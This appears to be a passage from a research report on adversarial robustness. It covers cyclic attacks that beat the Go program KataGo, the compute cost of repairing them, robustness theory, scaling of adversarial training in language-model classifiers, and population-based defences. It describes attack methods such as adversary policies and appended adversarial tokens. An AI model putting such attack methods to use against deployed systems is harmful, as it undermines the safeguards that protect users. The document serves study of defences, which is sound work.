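The compute columns are in GPU-days. A full defence would be feasible with ten variants, but with a thousand it would take far more compute than training KataGo itself. The experiment gives only a lower limit on $N$. The victims trained against nine adversaries, and three others could still beat the final victim, at least at 512 visits, so $N$ is at least twelve if each adversary counts as a separate variant. Variants may not even be countable, since rings can differ in size, position, surroundings and the shape of the stones inside.

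The assumption that each repair removes exactly one variant is also too simple. The early victims improved against the continuous adversary without ever playing it, so some repairs helped against more than one attack. Suppose instead that each round removes a fraction $g$ of the remaining variants. After $n$ rounds,

$$N(1-g)^n$$

variants remain. Starting from a thousand, it takes 66 rounds to get below one if $g$ is 10%, at a cost of about 40,000 GPU-days. If $g$ is 50%, it takes ten rounds and about 6,000 GPU-days. How well each repair generalises can therefore matter more than how many variants there are at the start. The evidence on this is poor, because improvement against the continuous adversary stopped after the fourth round.

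Attacks might also become harder to find as fewer remain. If the compute needed to find one is inversely proportional to the number of variants left, removing a hundred variants one by one would take about 300,000 GPU-days instead of 60,000. The experiment cannot confirm or rule this out. The attacks in rounds 4 and 5 took more compute than those in rounds 6 and 8, but the team stopped the later runs after a set amount of training.

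In the simple model, finding attacks takes about 95% of the compute, so a faster attack method would help much more than a faster defence. If finding attacks took a tenth as much compute, covering a hundred variants would take about 8,800 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for faster methods for this reason, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. One method they suggest is *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a network's internal signals directly, without having to find an input that causes the same disturbance.

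### Why robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can need many more training examples to resist an attack than to perform well without one. The attacker can slightly change every number in an input, such as the pixel values of an image.

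In the main example, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers that belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. The average input for a class is $y\theta$, where the entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size. Each entry of $x$ also has random noise of size $\sigma$, roughly $d^{1/4}$. This noise is much larger than the signal in any single entry, but there are many entries to combine.

One labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. Given an example $x$ with label $y$, the learner sets $w=yx$ and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x'_i$. This works because the true signal adds up to about $d$ across the entries, while the random errors mostly cancel.

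Now let the attacker change each entry by up to $\varepsilon$. They can shift the sum by as much as $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and these shifts do not cancel. With one example, most of each $w_i$ is noise of size $\sigma$, so the total shift is about $\varepsilon d\sigma$, which can easily exceed the signal. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each $w_i$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal is then larger than the shift if

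$$n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

In outline, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough, where $d$ is the number of input entries. They also prove that with fewer than roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learning method has an expected error under attack close to 50%, no better than guessing. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the extra data needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of $d$.

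A second example shows that the right classifier design can close the gap without extra data. Every entry is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the class slightly more often than not. A classifier that only takes a weighted sum of the entries again needs many more examples to resist attack. But if the classifier first rounds every entry back to +1 or −1, this removes the attacker's small changes, and one example is again enough.

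Schmidt and colleagues also trained image classifiers on attacked images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, their network learned to classify the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of new attacked images correctly. Similarly, the KataGo victims beat the adversaries they had trained against but not new ones.

Later work complicates the finding that more data is needed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's error under attack into inaccuracy on normal inputs and instability when those inputs change slightly. Only accuracy requires correct labels, so much of the extra data can be unlabelled. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that extra data can widen the difference in error between robust and ordinary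 classifiers before narrowing it.

None of these results gives the number of training games KataGo would need. They assume that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer the same, but in Go one extra stone can decide whether a group lives or dies. The adversary can also make large changes, since it can place stones anywhere on the board for hundreds of moves, and the victim's replies help create the losing position. The theory also assumes that training examples come from a fixed source, while self-play produces different positions as the program changes. For games, the theory mainly shows that a program can have an excellent record against ordinary opponents without having seen enough data to be robust.

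### Measured scaling in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the effect of adversarial training changes with the amount of computing used. They mostly studied language models trained as classifiers, for example to detect spam email, with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their main attack adds ten *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and keeps changing them until the classifier makes a mistake.

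Each defence round attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples and added them to a growing collection. The model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this collection and from normal texts. On several tasks, five rounds, which produced 1,000 new attacked examples in total, cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further training cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

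This is a harder test than playing a fixed adversary, because the attack searched for new tokens against the repaired model for each text. In that respect the classifiers did better than KataGo. However, the attack still placed its tokens at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved them to 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, but with the tokens at the beginning, the protection did not reliably carry over at any model size.

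Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing in total, because each round took more. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested. When the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate without doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that if the trend continues, defence could eventually take less computing than attack.

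*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters against attempts to make them answer harmful requests. Attacking larger models took more resources, but their robustness did not necessarily increase in proportion.

Howe and colleagues include the search for attacked examples in the compute used for defence, which matters for any comparison with Go. On the same basis, the nine-round KataGo defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, of which 282 went to the victims and the rest to the original adversary and the first eight attacks. The ninth attack then broke the defence with another 1,005 GPU-days, so by this count the defence took more compute than the attack that broke it.

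The curves measured on classifiers do not apply to games. An attack on a classifier changes ten tokens, and researchers see immediately whether it worked, so they can produce hundreds of new attacks in each round. The main attack also chooses its changes using the model's internal calculations, which the attacks on KataGo could not use. Each KataGo victim faced one new adversary per round, and training that adversary took hundreds of GPU-days. Attack success on the classifiers also rose smoothly with compute, whereas progress in the Go attacks sometimes came in sudden jumps.

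No comparable scaling law is publicly known for game-playing agents. Wang and colleagues proposed looking for one in future work in 2023, but later experiments did not vary the amount of defence while keeping the attack method and budget the same. Measuring it would require training victims with several amounts of adversarial training, then training several fresh adversaries against each and recording how much training they need to reach the same win rate at the same number of visits. Based on the compute figures above, this would take thousands of GPU-days on a full-size board. A smaller board would take less compute, but Tseng and colleagues advise against using one smaller than 13 by 13, because their adversaries' characteristic attacks stop working on very small boards, where the victim can play almost perfectly.

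## Why the repair does not generalise

An amateur who knows to capture the stones inside the ring can defend against every cyclic attack in the study by Tseng and colleagues, but KataGo had to learn the variants almost one at a time.

More search does not fix the weakness. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. With 1 billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. A lasting repair therefore has to change how the network evaluates these positions.

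An explanation has to account for both why KataGo had this weakness and why training on some rings helped so little with others. Most of the available evidence is about the first question.

### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer calculates new numbers for every point on the board from the previous numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. Apart from a few board-wide summaries, information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers.

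Wang and colleagues report David Wu's hypothesis that the network evaluates a group by passing information along its stones, but cannot detect when that information has travelled all the way around a ring. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Number the stones in a group and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, with no liberty shared between stones. In every layer, each stone passes its own liberties to the stone on its right, plus everything it has received from the left. The total that has reached stone $i$ from the left after $t$ layers is then

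$$a_i(t+1)=\ell_{i-1}+a_{i-1}(t),\qquad a_i(0)=0$$

The same happens in the other direction, giving a total $b_i(t)$ from the right. The estimate at stone $i$ is $\ell_i+a_i(t)+b_i(t)$.

In a line of 16 stones where every fourth stone has one liberty, the group has four liberties. The end stones receive nothing from their open side. After 15 layers, the estimate at every stone is 4, and further layers do not change it.

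If the line is bent into a closed ring around a three-by-three space and still has four liberties, the messages no longer stop. After 40 layers, they have gone around the ring two and a half times in each direction, and each stone has received a count of ten liberties from each side. The estimate is therefore 20 or 21, about five times the true number, so a group that is about to lose a race can look completely safe.

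Stopping the messages halfway around would remove most of the error, but halfway is 8 layers for this ring and 15 for a ring of 30 stones. A network that learned the right stopping point for one size would still miscount the liberties of another. A general solution would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn. Wu argues that ordinary training does little to teach the network this, because large rings are rare. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common and fit within a few layers. In 2023, he was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

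There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical positions in which changing one or two stones breaks the ring. In one pair, the change does not affect the score, the number of liberties, which groups are alive or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards completely differently. Wu saw the same effect when he edited positions, even when the inside stones remained surrounded.

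The evidence for double counting is weaker. KataGo's input already includes some liberty counts, calculated by ordinary code, so the network has less need to count liberties itself. But a ring in a real game often consists of several groups joined by connections that the opponent can threaten, and the network has to evaluate the whole structure. Wang and colleagues found that it could misjudge a ring even when one stone was still missing. The network may be repeatedly counting some looser measure of safety, such as possible eyes or connections.

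### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates in each layer. They compared nine versions of KataGo's 40-block network: the one from June 2022, four earlier versions and four later ones. The last two had trained on seeded ring positions.

On a board with a ring, all versions of the network had similar activations up to about layer 11. From about layer 21, the two repaired networks differed from the June 2022 network far more than the others did. A similar amount of ordinary training changed the activations much less.

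The clearest differences were in layer 26, which has 256 *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed across the whole board between the June 2022 network and the latest repaired one. The same channels stood out when the researchers used only the June 2022 network and compared a ring with its broken version. The difference was fainter when the ring was alive, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the researchers changed a different stone.

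Training on rings and breaking a ring therefore affect some of the same channels. Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the source of the error, since the repaired networks already differ in earlier layers. The channels might also carry the network's general estimate of who is winning, which changes when the ring breaks. That would explain why the difference is smaller for a living ring, where a break should not change who is winning.

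The late divergence fits the double-counting explanation, because messages begin to overlap only after travelling halfway around the ring. However, any judgement that depends on a large part of the board takes many layers to form, so the divergence could be late for another reason. The analysis also covers only a handful of positions and does not test whether changing the suspect channels improves the evaluation.

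Newer research on group safety has used KataGo's outputs instead. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to map how groups and contested areas affect one another. These maps show what the network predicts about a group, but not how it computes that prediction. The paper checks its maps against Leela Zero, but this check is little help with rings because Leela Zero misjudges them too.

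### Many kinds of ring, few examples

In 2024, after the team had found the later attacks, Wu put more emphasis on how much ring fights vary. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be in a race for liberties with an outside group, or its player may be trying to make eyes for it. There may also be kos, loose connections, or a ring inside the ring.

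A crude count starts with five ring sizes, three kinds of eye, three states of the inside group and two kinds of fight, which make 90 combinations. If three groups are involved, each with two to six liberties, the total is 90 × 125 = 11,250. By the rough estimate in the previous section, KataGo's official run needed between 60,000 and 225,000 rows from seeded games to learn to beat the original adversary. That would be only 5 to 20 rows per combination, and many of those rows come from the same games.

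Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He thinks the network applies too little of what it has learned about ordinary fights to ring fights, which leaves many separate flaws. An adversary finds one or two of these more or less by chance, and once it is winning, training puts little pressure on it to find others. This would explain why the attacks in the nine-round experiment kept changing shape.

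The human defence avoids most of this complexity. A player who captures the inside group early does not have to work out who would win a race between the ring and the stones around it. KataGo has no rule for capturing that group early and relies on its evaluation of each position.

Cautious play can sometimes defeat the attack even when the network misjudges the position. As the original adversary got better against KataGo's strongest network during training, it started to do worse against a much earlier one. The team's Go expert doubts that the early network detected the trap. When far ahead, the early network often made unnecessary defensive captures, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack.

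KataGo's evaluations can also fail to reflect a simple rule when no ring is involved. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, though one missed reply can lose the game. The position would never arise in normal play. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

The gift attack also fits Wu's explanation. The shape in which KataGo gives away two stones occurs fairly often in normal games, where the superko rule usually makes no difference. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in the adversary's positions. His best guess is that the network had learned to treat the gift as harmless, and did so even in the rare case where the gift loses the game. The mistake involves only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged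 ring.

### Programs with other network designs

If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. Wang's team had tried convolutional networks that look at a larger neighbourhood in each layer, without success. Those networks were trained on KataGo's recorded games, however, so they might have learned the weakness from the data.

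Tseng and colleagues tested a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into patches of two points by two and lets each patch draw on information from every other patch in every layer. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs but replaced the convolutional layers between them. The final network had 16 layers and about as many parameters as KataGo's 18-block design. Training took 563 GPU-days and used only games generated by the team's own transformers.

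At 32,768 visits per move, the transformer had an estimated rating of 3,863 Elo, just below the highest human rating. At 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after falling behind in the flying dagger opening. It had not trained on the seeded positions that corrected KataGo's play in this opening.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, with no further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, usually with a small inside group and a very crowded board.

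*Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, describes a game in which, on move 255, the transformer did capture the stones inside its ring. The adversary then played back into the empty space, built a new group there and captured the ring 80 moves later. The human rule therefore has to include watching that space after the first capture. Kellin Pelrine also used a cyclic attack to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

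For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network by self-play. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack did not depend on the transformer's design. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and the weakness did not fade as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may have a slight advantage.

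The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, and it misjudged a hand-made ring on an 11-by-11 board while using 512 visits. These failures are evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to judge a ring that covers much of the board, since the transformer should then do better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

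*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reports a larger benefit from combining the two designs in a network called ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. For full-size Go, the paper compares a ten-block ResTNet, including three transformer blocks, with a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. Both networks trained on a million games between strong human amateurs.

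The first test used 24 of the original adversary's games against KataGo, each with a ring. The networks predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predictions range from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. On average, ResTNet's predictions were much less wrong than the convolutional network's, but no more accurate than always predicting 0.

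Ju and colleagues then had both networks play the adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each position. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted the outcome of ladders more accurately (80.01% compared with 59.15%). A ladder can depend on stones on the far side of the board, so the mixed design probably helps the network use distant information.

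| Network | Design | Training games | Original adversary's win rate | Win rate after training against this network |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Convolutional | Self-play | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | The adversary's original victim |
| Tseng and colleagues' transformer | Transformer | Self-play | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Ju and colleagues' comparison network | Convolutional | Human games | 70.44% from ring positions | Not part of the test |
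| ResTNet | Mixed | Human games | 23.91% from ring positions | Not part of the test |

ResTNet achieved its result against a fixed attack. The transformer also did very well against the original adversary until the adversary trained against it. The two results are not directly comparable, because the adversary had to create the ring itself against the transformer but started with one against ResTNet. Still, they give no reason to expect ResTNet to withstand a retrained attack.

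Convolutional layers are therefore not necessary for the weakness, though they may make it worse. Double counting is still a possible explanation, because a transformer can also learn to pass information between neighbouring patches. Nobody has looked for this in the transformer's activations. Neither the transformer nor ResTNet had been repaired before these tests, so it is also unknown whether their designs would generalise better from training on rings.

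### What self-play leaves out

Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer, and they regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits gains little from exploring. It can learn a method of judging groups that works in all the games it plays but fails badly on rings. Self-play would also explain why Go programs from different developers share the weakness, since nearly all of them learned in a similar way.

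Ju and colleagues' comparison network complicates this explanation because it learned from human games and still lost 70.44% of its games from ring positions to the adversary. It was far weaker than KataGo, so some of those losses may reflect generally poor play. But large rings are rare in human games too, so a training set with few rings may be enough to produce the weakness, whether or not the games come from self-play.

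Seeded positions and games against adversaries both put KataGo into ring fights that it would not have reached in self-play, so the limits of self-play alone do not explain why the repairs generalised so poorly.

Alternatively, the network might be unable to recognise rings at all. It might only learn to avoid them in one part of the board, then forget this when the adversary moves the attack elsewhere. The nine-round experiment is evidence against this, because later victims kept their defences against all the earlier adversaries.

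### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The double-counting and rare-data explanations are compatible. If large rings rarely appear in training, a faulty way of counting rarely hurts the network's results, so training does little to correct it. But the explanations suggest different repairs. If all ring errors come from one faulty calculation, correcting it should help with every variant, whereas fixing many separate flaws would take much broader training data.

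Researchers could use the channels in layer 26 to test whether the variants share a mechanism or exploit separate flaws. They could copy the channels' values from a position with a broken ring into the matching position with an intact one, check whether the network's evaluation improves, and then repeat this with rings from the later adversaries. If the same change helped with all of them, the variants would probably share a mechanism. If it helped only with the original kind of ring, separate flaws would be more likely. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because the shared error might be in an earlier layer.

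A second experiment would vary the network design and the training data together. A program could generate thousands of ring positions close to the final capture, where search can reliably find the result. Researchers would train a convolutional network and a transformer on some kinds of ring and keep other kinds for testing. If both networks improved on the unseen kinds as the training set became more varied, lack of data would be the main problem. If only the transformer improved, the convolutional design would be limiting the repair. If neither improved, even broad training on rings would not teach these networks the general rule. Researchers would also have to train new adversaries against the resulting programs, since evaluating generated positions well doesn't guarantee good play against an opponent trained to find exceptions.

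Testing the role of self-play would require keeping the network and the amount of training the same and changing only the opponents the network trains against.

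## Training against many opponents instead of one

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) compared players trained by self-play with otherwise similar players trained against a population of opponents, testing both against newly trained adversaries. In one small game, a population of 80 opponents almost doubled the training an adversary needed, but training the defender took 81 times as much compute as self-play. In the other game, two opponents worked as well as sixteen.

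The number of opponents needed to train a defence can therefore differ enormously between games, and nobody knows the number for Go. One procedure for adding opponents is proven to end with a strategy that no one can exploit, but the proof assumes that each new opponent is the best possible one.

### Why one opponent is not enough

In Gleave and colleagues' robot contest, the adversary that first beat the runner lies contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner falls over without touching it. To check that the sight of the adversary caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a constant. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it lost more often to a normal opponent, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

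The new adversaries beat the retrained runner by lying flat on the ground so that it trips over them. Gleave and colleagues see some progress in this, because an adversary now has to touch the retrained runner to beat it. But the tripping adversaries also beat the original runner, so this weakness existed from the start, and practice against one adversary did not remove it.

Practice against strange behaviour in general would probably not have helped, because an opponent that moved at random and one that stayed still each won less than 1% of games against the original runner. A useful training opponent has to come from a search for ways to win. Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding such opponents to a pool, and training each one for a long time against a fixed opponent.

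Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried simple retraining in the strategy game StarCraft II. The victim is a team of units that has to destroy an enemy army. The adversary controls neutral units that don't fight but can disrupt the team's behaviour by moving around nearby.

Retraining raised the team's win rate from 0% to 80% when three adversarial units were present, but lowered it from 95% to 35% when they were absent. Peng and colleagues write that the retraining did not converge, so these figures may describe a policy that was still changing. Their text and their results table also name different maps. Even so, the loss of ordinary skill is similar to that of the robot runner that trained only against its adversary.

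The three adversarial units acted together and their policies stayed fixed during the retraining, so the team practised against a single joint strategy rather than three different opponents. The experiment shows the downside of practising against one strategy, but it does not test whether practising against several would help.

### Populations of up to 80 opponents

Czempin and Gleave call the player they want to protect the *protagonist*. It trains against $n$ opponents that share a network design and differ only in their random starting weights. The opponents train against a frozen protagonist, then the protagonist trains against all the frozen opponents, and the two phases alternate. With $\pi_\theta$ for the protagonist and $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$ for the opponents, the two phases aim at

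$$\max_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(\pi_\theta,\omega_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\omega_i}\;u(\omega_i,\pi_\theta)\ \text{ for each } i$$

The opponents keep learning, so a protagonist that memorises an answer to one exploit soon faces another. Each of the $n$ opponents trains for as many steps as the protagonist, so the whole run takes $n+1$ times the protagonist's training steps.

Czempin and Gleave's first game, *Laser Tag*, takes place on a grid with obstacles, and each player sees only part of it. A player who hits the other with a light beam gains a point, and the other loses one. They trained five self-play players for 25 million steps each, and did the same with protagonists facing populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. They then attacked every player with three new adversaries and recorded how many steps the adversaries needed before they outscored it.

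The adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average against the self-play players, less than 60% of the training those players had received. Training against larger populations generally raised the number of steps needed, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. The adversaries needed almost twice as many steps against players trained with 80 opponents as against the self-play players.

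This improvement required much more training for the defender. A run with 80 opponents takes 81 × 25 = 2,025 million steps in total, and the adversaries overcame the resulting player in roughly 30 million. The attack's training fell from about 60% of the defender's total to about 1.5%. Czempin and Gleave still think the extra training can be worthwhile, because a developer may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play against the finished program. They argue that more self-play would not have been a useful way to use the extra compute once the player had stopped improving.

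The result changed when Czempin and Gleave trained the adversaries for longer, up to 50 million steps. After about 20 million steps, the adversaries' average score got worse against the self-play players but kept improving against the population-trained players, eventually becoming positive. By the end, the self-play players looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play player is less stable. If so, the falling scores are due more to failed adversary training than to good defence by the self-play players.

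The self-play players also varied widely, with some very hard to exploit and others easy. Training a self-play player and attacking it for 50 million steps takes 75 million steps in total, so with the compute for one run with 80 opponents, a developer could instead train and test 27 self-play players and keep the most robust. Czempin and Gleave did not try this.

Their second game, *Simple Push*, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the target. The aggressor does well if it gets close to the target while the defender stays far away, so it has to watch the defender for clues. In the original version of the game, Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary. They then let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore these symbols, but an adversary could use them to confuse the aggressor when 50 or more were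 available, though not when there were only 10.

Training the aggressor against two opponents made it much more robust than self-play did. To beat it, new adversaries needed at least as many training steps as the aggressor had used, and even with twice as many they won only by a small margin. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents did no better than two. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to Simple Push allowing only a handful of broad strategies, whereas the details of play in Laser Tag can vary much more.

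They expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions are possible. This idea is hard to apply to Go, where the cyclic attack looks like one broad strategy to a human, but KataGo had to learn its variants almost separately. The relevant number is how many strategies the network treats as different, which no one can work out from the rules of the game.

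An attack in the nine-round experiment took 568 GPU-days on average, so training 80 adversaries for Go would take about 45,000 GPU-days, or twice the compute used to train the June 2022 KataGo network. This estimate assumes each adversary trains only once, but in Czempin and Gleave's method, all of them keep training as the victim changes.

### Adding the best response, one opponent at a time

In Czempin and Gleave's experiments, the number of opponents was fixed in advance and only their random starting weights made them different. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, instead adds opponents until no new one can win. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Marc Lanctot and others, introduced this procedure. An *oracle* here is any method that returns a good response to given opponents, such as reinforcement learning. PSRO repeats four steps:

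1. Play all the policies found so far against one another and enter the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy, and calculate a good mixture of policies for it, for example its Nash equilibrium.
3. Freeze the mixture and train a new policy to beat it.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to the first step.

The third step is the same as training an adversary against a frozen victim, except that the victim may use a different policy in each game. If the mixture always contains only the newest policy, PSRO becomes a series of best responses, each to the one before. The nine-round Go experiment was close to this, except that old games stayed in the victims' training data.

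PSRO normally starts with a policy that moves at random, which in rock-paper-scissors is already perfect. Starting with always-rock shows how the procedure works:

| Policies in the population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | What the response earns per game |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any hand | 0 |

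After the second round, the mixture contains only paper, because paper never loses to rock. But rock remains in the population and becomes useful again once scissors joins it, which keeps the learner from cycling through the same strategies. The table also shows that exploitability can hide progress for a while, since it stays at 1 until the last missing strategy appears and then drops to zero.

PSRO provably succeeds in a symmetric game with a finite number of *deterministic* policies, meaning policies that always make the same choice in the same situation. Such a game has value 0, and no policy already in the population earns more than 0 against the table's equilibrium mixture. A best response that earns more than 0 must therefore be new to the population. The population can grow only a finite number of times, so eventually the best response earns 0, and the mixture then has zero exploitability.

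### What the guarantee leaves open in a large game

The proof requires an exact best response, and reinforcement learning gives only an approximate one. Suppose a trained response $\hat\sigma$ to the mixture $\mu$ earns at most $\gamma$, and the true best response would earn up to $\delta$ more. Then

$$\text{expl}(\mu)\le\gamma+\delta$$

When training fails to find a winning response, $\gamma$ is close to zero, but this is weak evidence that no winning response exists if $\delta$ may be large. The attacks on the final nine-round victim show how large $\delta$ can be. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary's win rate was 55 percentage points below that of the last adversary in the series, so it was at least that far short of the best response, and a developer who had run only the atari attack would have stopped too early.

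The number of rounds is another problem. A game with 100 situations and two choices in each has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$. PSRO may need only a few of them, since some games have simple solutions, but the proof doesn't rule out having to go through them all. PSRO also has to fill in a table with $k^m$ entries for $m$ players with $k$ policies each, and every entry needs enough games for a reliable average.

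The procedure protects a mixture of policies, not any single policy. To use it, a developer would have to select a policy at random before each game or train one network to imitate the mixture. Mixing the existing Go victims would achieve very little, because the last adversary in the nine-round experiment beats every victim in the series and therefore every mixture of them. The population would need a victim that resists this attack.

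Even so, training against a population can work far better than self-play when a game is strongly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several versions of PSRO in Colonel Blotto, a game in which both players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and in a continuous variant of it. Training against the equilibrium mixture did much better than self-play, and training against a uniform mixture of the whole population did about as well as the equilibrium mixture.

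Balduzzi and colleagues' own variant, *rectified Nash response*, did better still. It trains policies to increase their advantage over opponents they already beat and to ignore those they lose to, so that different policies develop different strengths. They count policies as diverse only if their differences change who wins. By this standard, opponents that all lose add no useful variety, however differently they play, which is consistent with the robot runner's easy wins against random movement.

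### How many strategies a cycle can contain

Balduzzi and colleagues also explain why a population can look complete when it is not. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better and rock is useless. Adding scissors shows that rock is part of a cycle, because it beats scissors. The cyclic adversary in Go similarly looks like a very bad player until it plays KataGo.

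Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that cycles in real games can be extremely long. Suppose each player can use its early moves to send the other $n$ bits of information before the result is decided. Each can then announce a number between 1 and $2^n$. The players can look up the two numbers in any agreed table of who should win, and play the rest of the game to produce that result. Every possible pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies can therefore occur in the game, including one cycle through all of them.

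Even in noughts and crosses, a set of 47 strategies can have any pattern of wins and losses against one another. Czarnecki and colleagues restrict the opening moves in Go to half the board and show that players can exchange at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) strategies. In StarCraft and similar video games, players can exchange at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

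No developer could train against a cycle of that length. But the strategies in it are weak, since they spend much of the game sending signals and sometimes lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that real games resemble a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is widest in the middle and narrow near perfect play, where results depend mostly on skill. They found this shape in the nine real games they examined.

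If the hypothesis is right, a strong program needs fewer opponents than a weak one. Czarnecki and colleagues make this precise for a game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. In their procedure, a developer keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats all the current members. They prove that this procedure converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. When the population contains a whole layer, any strategy that beats all its members must come from a higher layer.

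The Go adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. This cycle fits the description of layers badly. If the description were right, no player could be in a higher layer than a player that beats it, so all three would have to be in the same layer. That layer would extend from amateur level to well above the best humans, and a population would have to be large enough to cover it.

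Czarnecki and colleagues could reply that the top narrows near perfect play, and that KataGo, though superhuman, is still far from perfect. The Go exploits do not contradict that version of the claim, but it gives developers little reassurance today because it places the narrow part above the strongest existing programs.

Another reply is that learning programs have trouble with cycles that humans avoid. Czarnecki and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. A sample of ordinary strong players would not reveal such weaknesses, because none of them would have trained to exploit a particular program.

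### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, makes the search for exploits part of the main training run. Its agents train in a *league*, a growing population that includes frozen copies of earlier agents. The *main agents* learn to beat the whole league, while the *exploiters* look for weaknesses. Some exploiters attack only the current main agents, and others look for weaknesses shared by the entire league. Frozen copies of successful exploiters stay in the league, so the main agents have to learn to beat them.

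This differs from the nine-round Go experiment in two ways that could matter. The main agents kept playing new games against many earlier opponents, whereas each Go victim played only the latest adversary and relied on recorded games for the rest. DeepMind also periodically reset exploiters to an earlier starting point. Similar resets might have helped the Go adversaries that seem to have become stuck.

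Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploiters as an example of how a learning algorithm can find a strategy that beats certain opponents but is itself very weak. A league therefore needs other agents as well as exploiters, since a program that learned only from exploiters could lose its ability to play normally, as the robot runner did.

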